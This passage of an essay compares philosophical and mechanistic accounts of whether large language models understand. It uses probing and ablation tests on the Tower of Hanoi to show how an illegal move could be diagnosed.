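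The code result suggests that the models knew what to do but couldn't carry it out unaided, much as people use paper for long calculations. The counting result is harder to explain this way, because changing the punctuation doesn't make the task any longer.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to research whose results can't be checked quickly. Suppose someone asks a model to invent a better way of training neural networks and lets it run a limited number of experiments. The model would have to work out what caused any improvement and judge honestly how much it had found. A proof checker can't help with either task, so a model that proves theorems could still do badly at this kind of research.

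### Accounts that could decide a case

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer (2023) suggest that there may be several modes of understanding, each suited to different problems. They expected large statistical models to do best on problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best on problems with limited knowledge and strong causal mechanisms. On this view, people should be better at inventing a training method from a few experiments. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to reconcile with it, because the recorded knowledge didn't include the answer and most of it assumed the hypothesis was true.

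Their proposal helps explain why a system that proves theorems might miscount, and it discourages treating each failure as proof that the system understands nothing. But it provides no way to tell an unfamiliar mode of understanding from a lack of understanding, which would require a standard that a system could fail.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding based on a model's internal mechanisms. A model has conceptual understanding if it has an internal feature that unites the different ways something can appear. It has factual understanding if it connects such features to represent the current state of the world and updates them as the world changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding if it no longer relies on a collection of separate facts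 and has a compact mechanism that links them.

Suppose a model is solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. If it has conceptual understanding, the same feature should become active whether the text mentions "disk 1", "the smallest ring" or the last number in the list [3, 2, 1]. If it has factual understanding, a probe should be able to read each disk's position from the model's activations after every move, and editing a position there should change the next move to match.

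The Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a short rule. The smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between, only one legal move doesn't involve that disk. A model with principled understanding should have a mechanism that applies this rule to any number of disks. If researchers disabled that mechanism, the model should get worse at both the four-disk and nine-disk puzzles. A model that had memorised a separate solution for each size would have no such shared mechanism.

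Suppose that on its 40th move the model puts disk 4 on top of disk 2, which is illegal. The move alone wouldn't settle the dispute between Apple and its critics. But if a probe shows that the model represented disk 2 on another peg, and the move would have been right in that position, then the model had the principle but lost track of the disks. If it represented every disk correctly and still made the move, it either lacked the principle or had it without it affecting the move. Researchers could confirm the first diagnosis by correcting the position of disk 2 inside the model, which should correct the move.

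The answer may well be mixed. Beckmann and Queloz stress that models often run several mechanisms at once, some general and some only rules of thumb. The taxi models and Othello-GPT's late moves also suggest this. A model could then have the principle but override it in a few positions that look familiar, which would produce errors much like those in Checkers Jumping. Bender could accept all this and still deny that the model means anything by "disk", since none of the three levels requires contact with real disks.

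The standard is also hard to apply because it requires access to a model's internal activity. Shojaee and colleagues used most of their models through the companies' interfaces and couldn't observe that activity. The model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is available only within OpenAI, so for now only OpenAI could run these tests on it.
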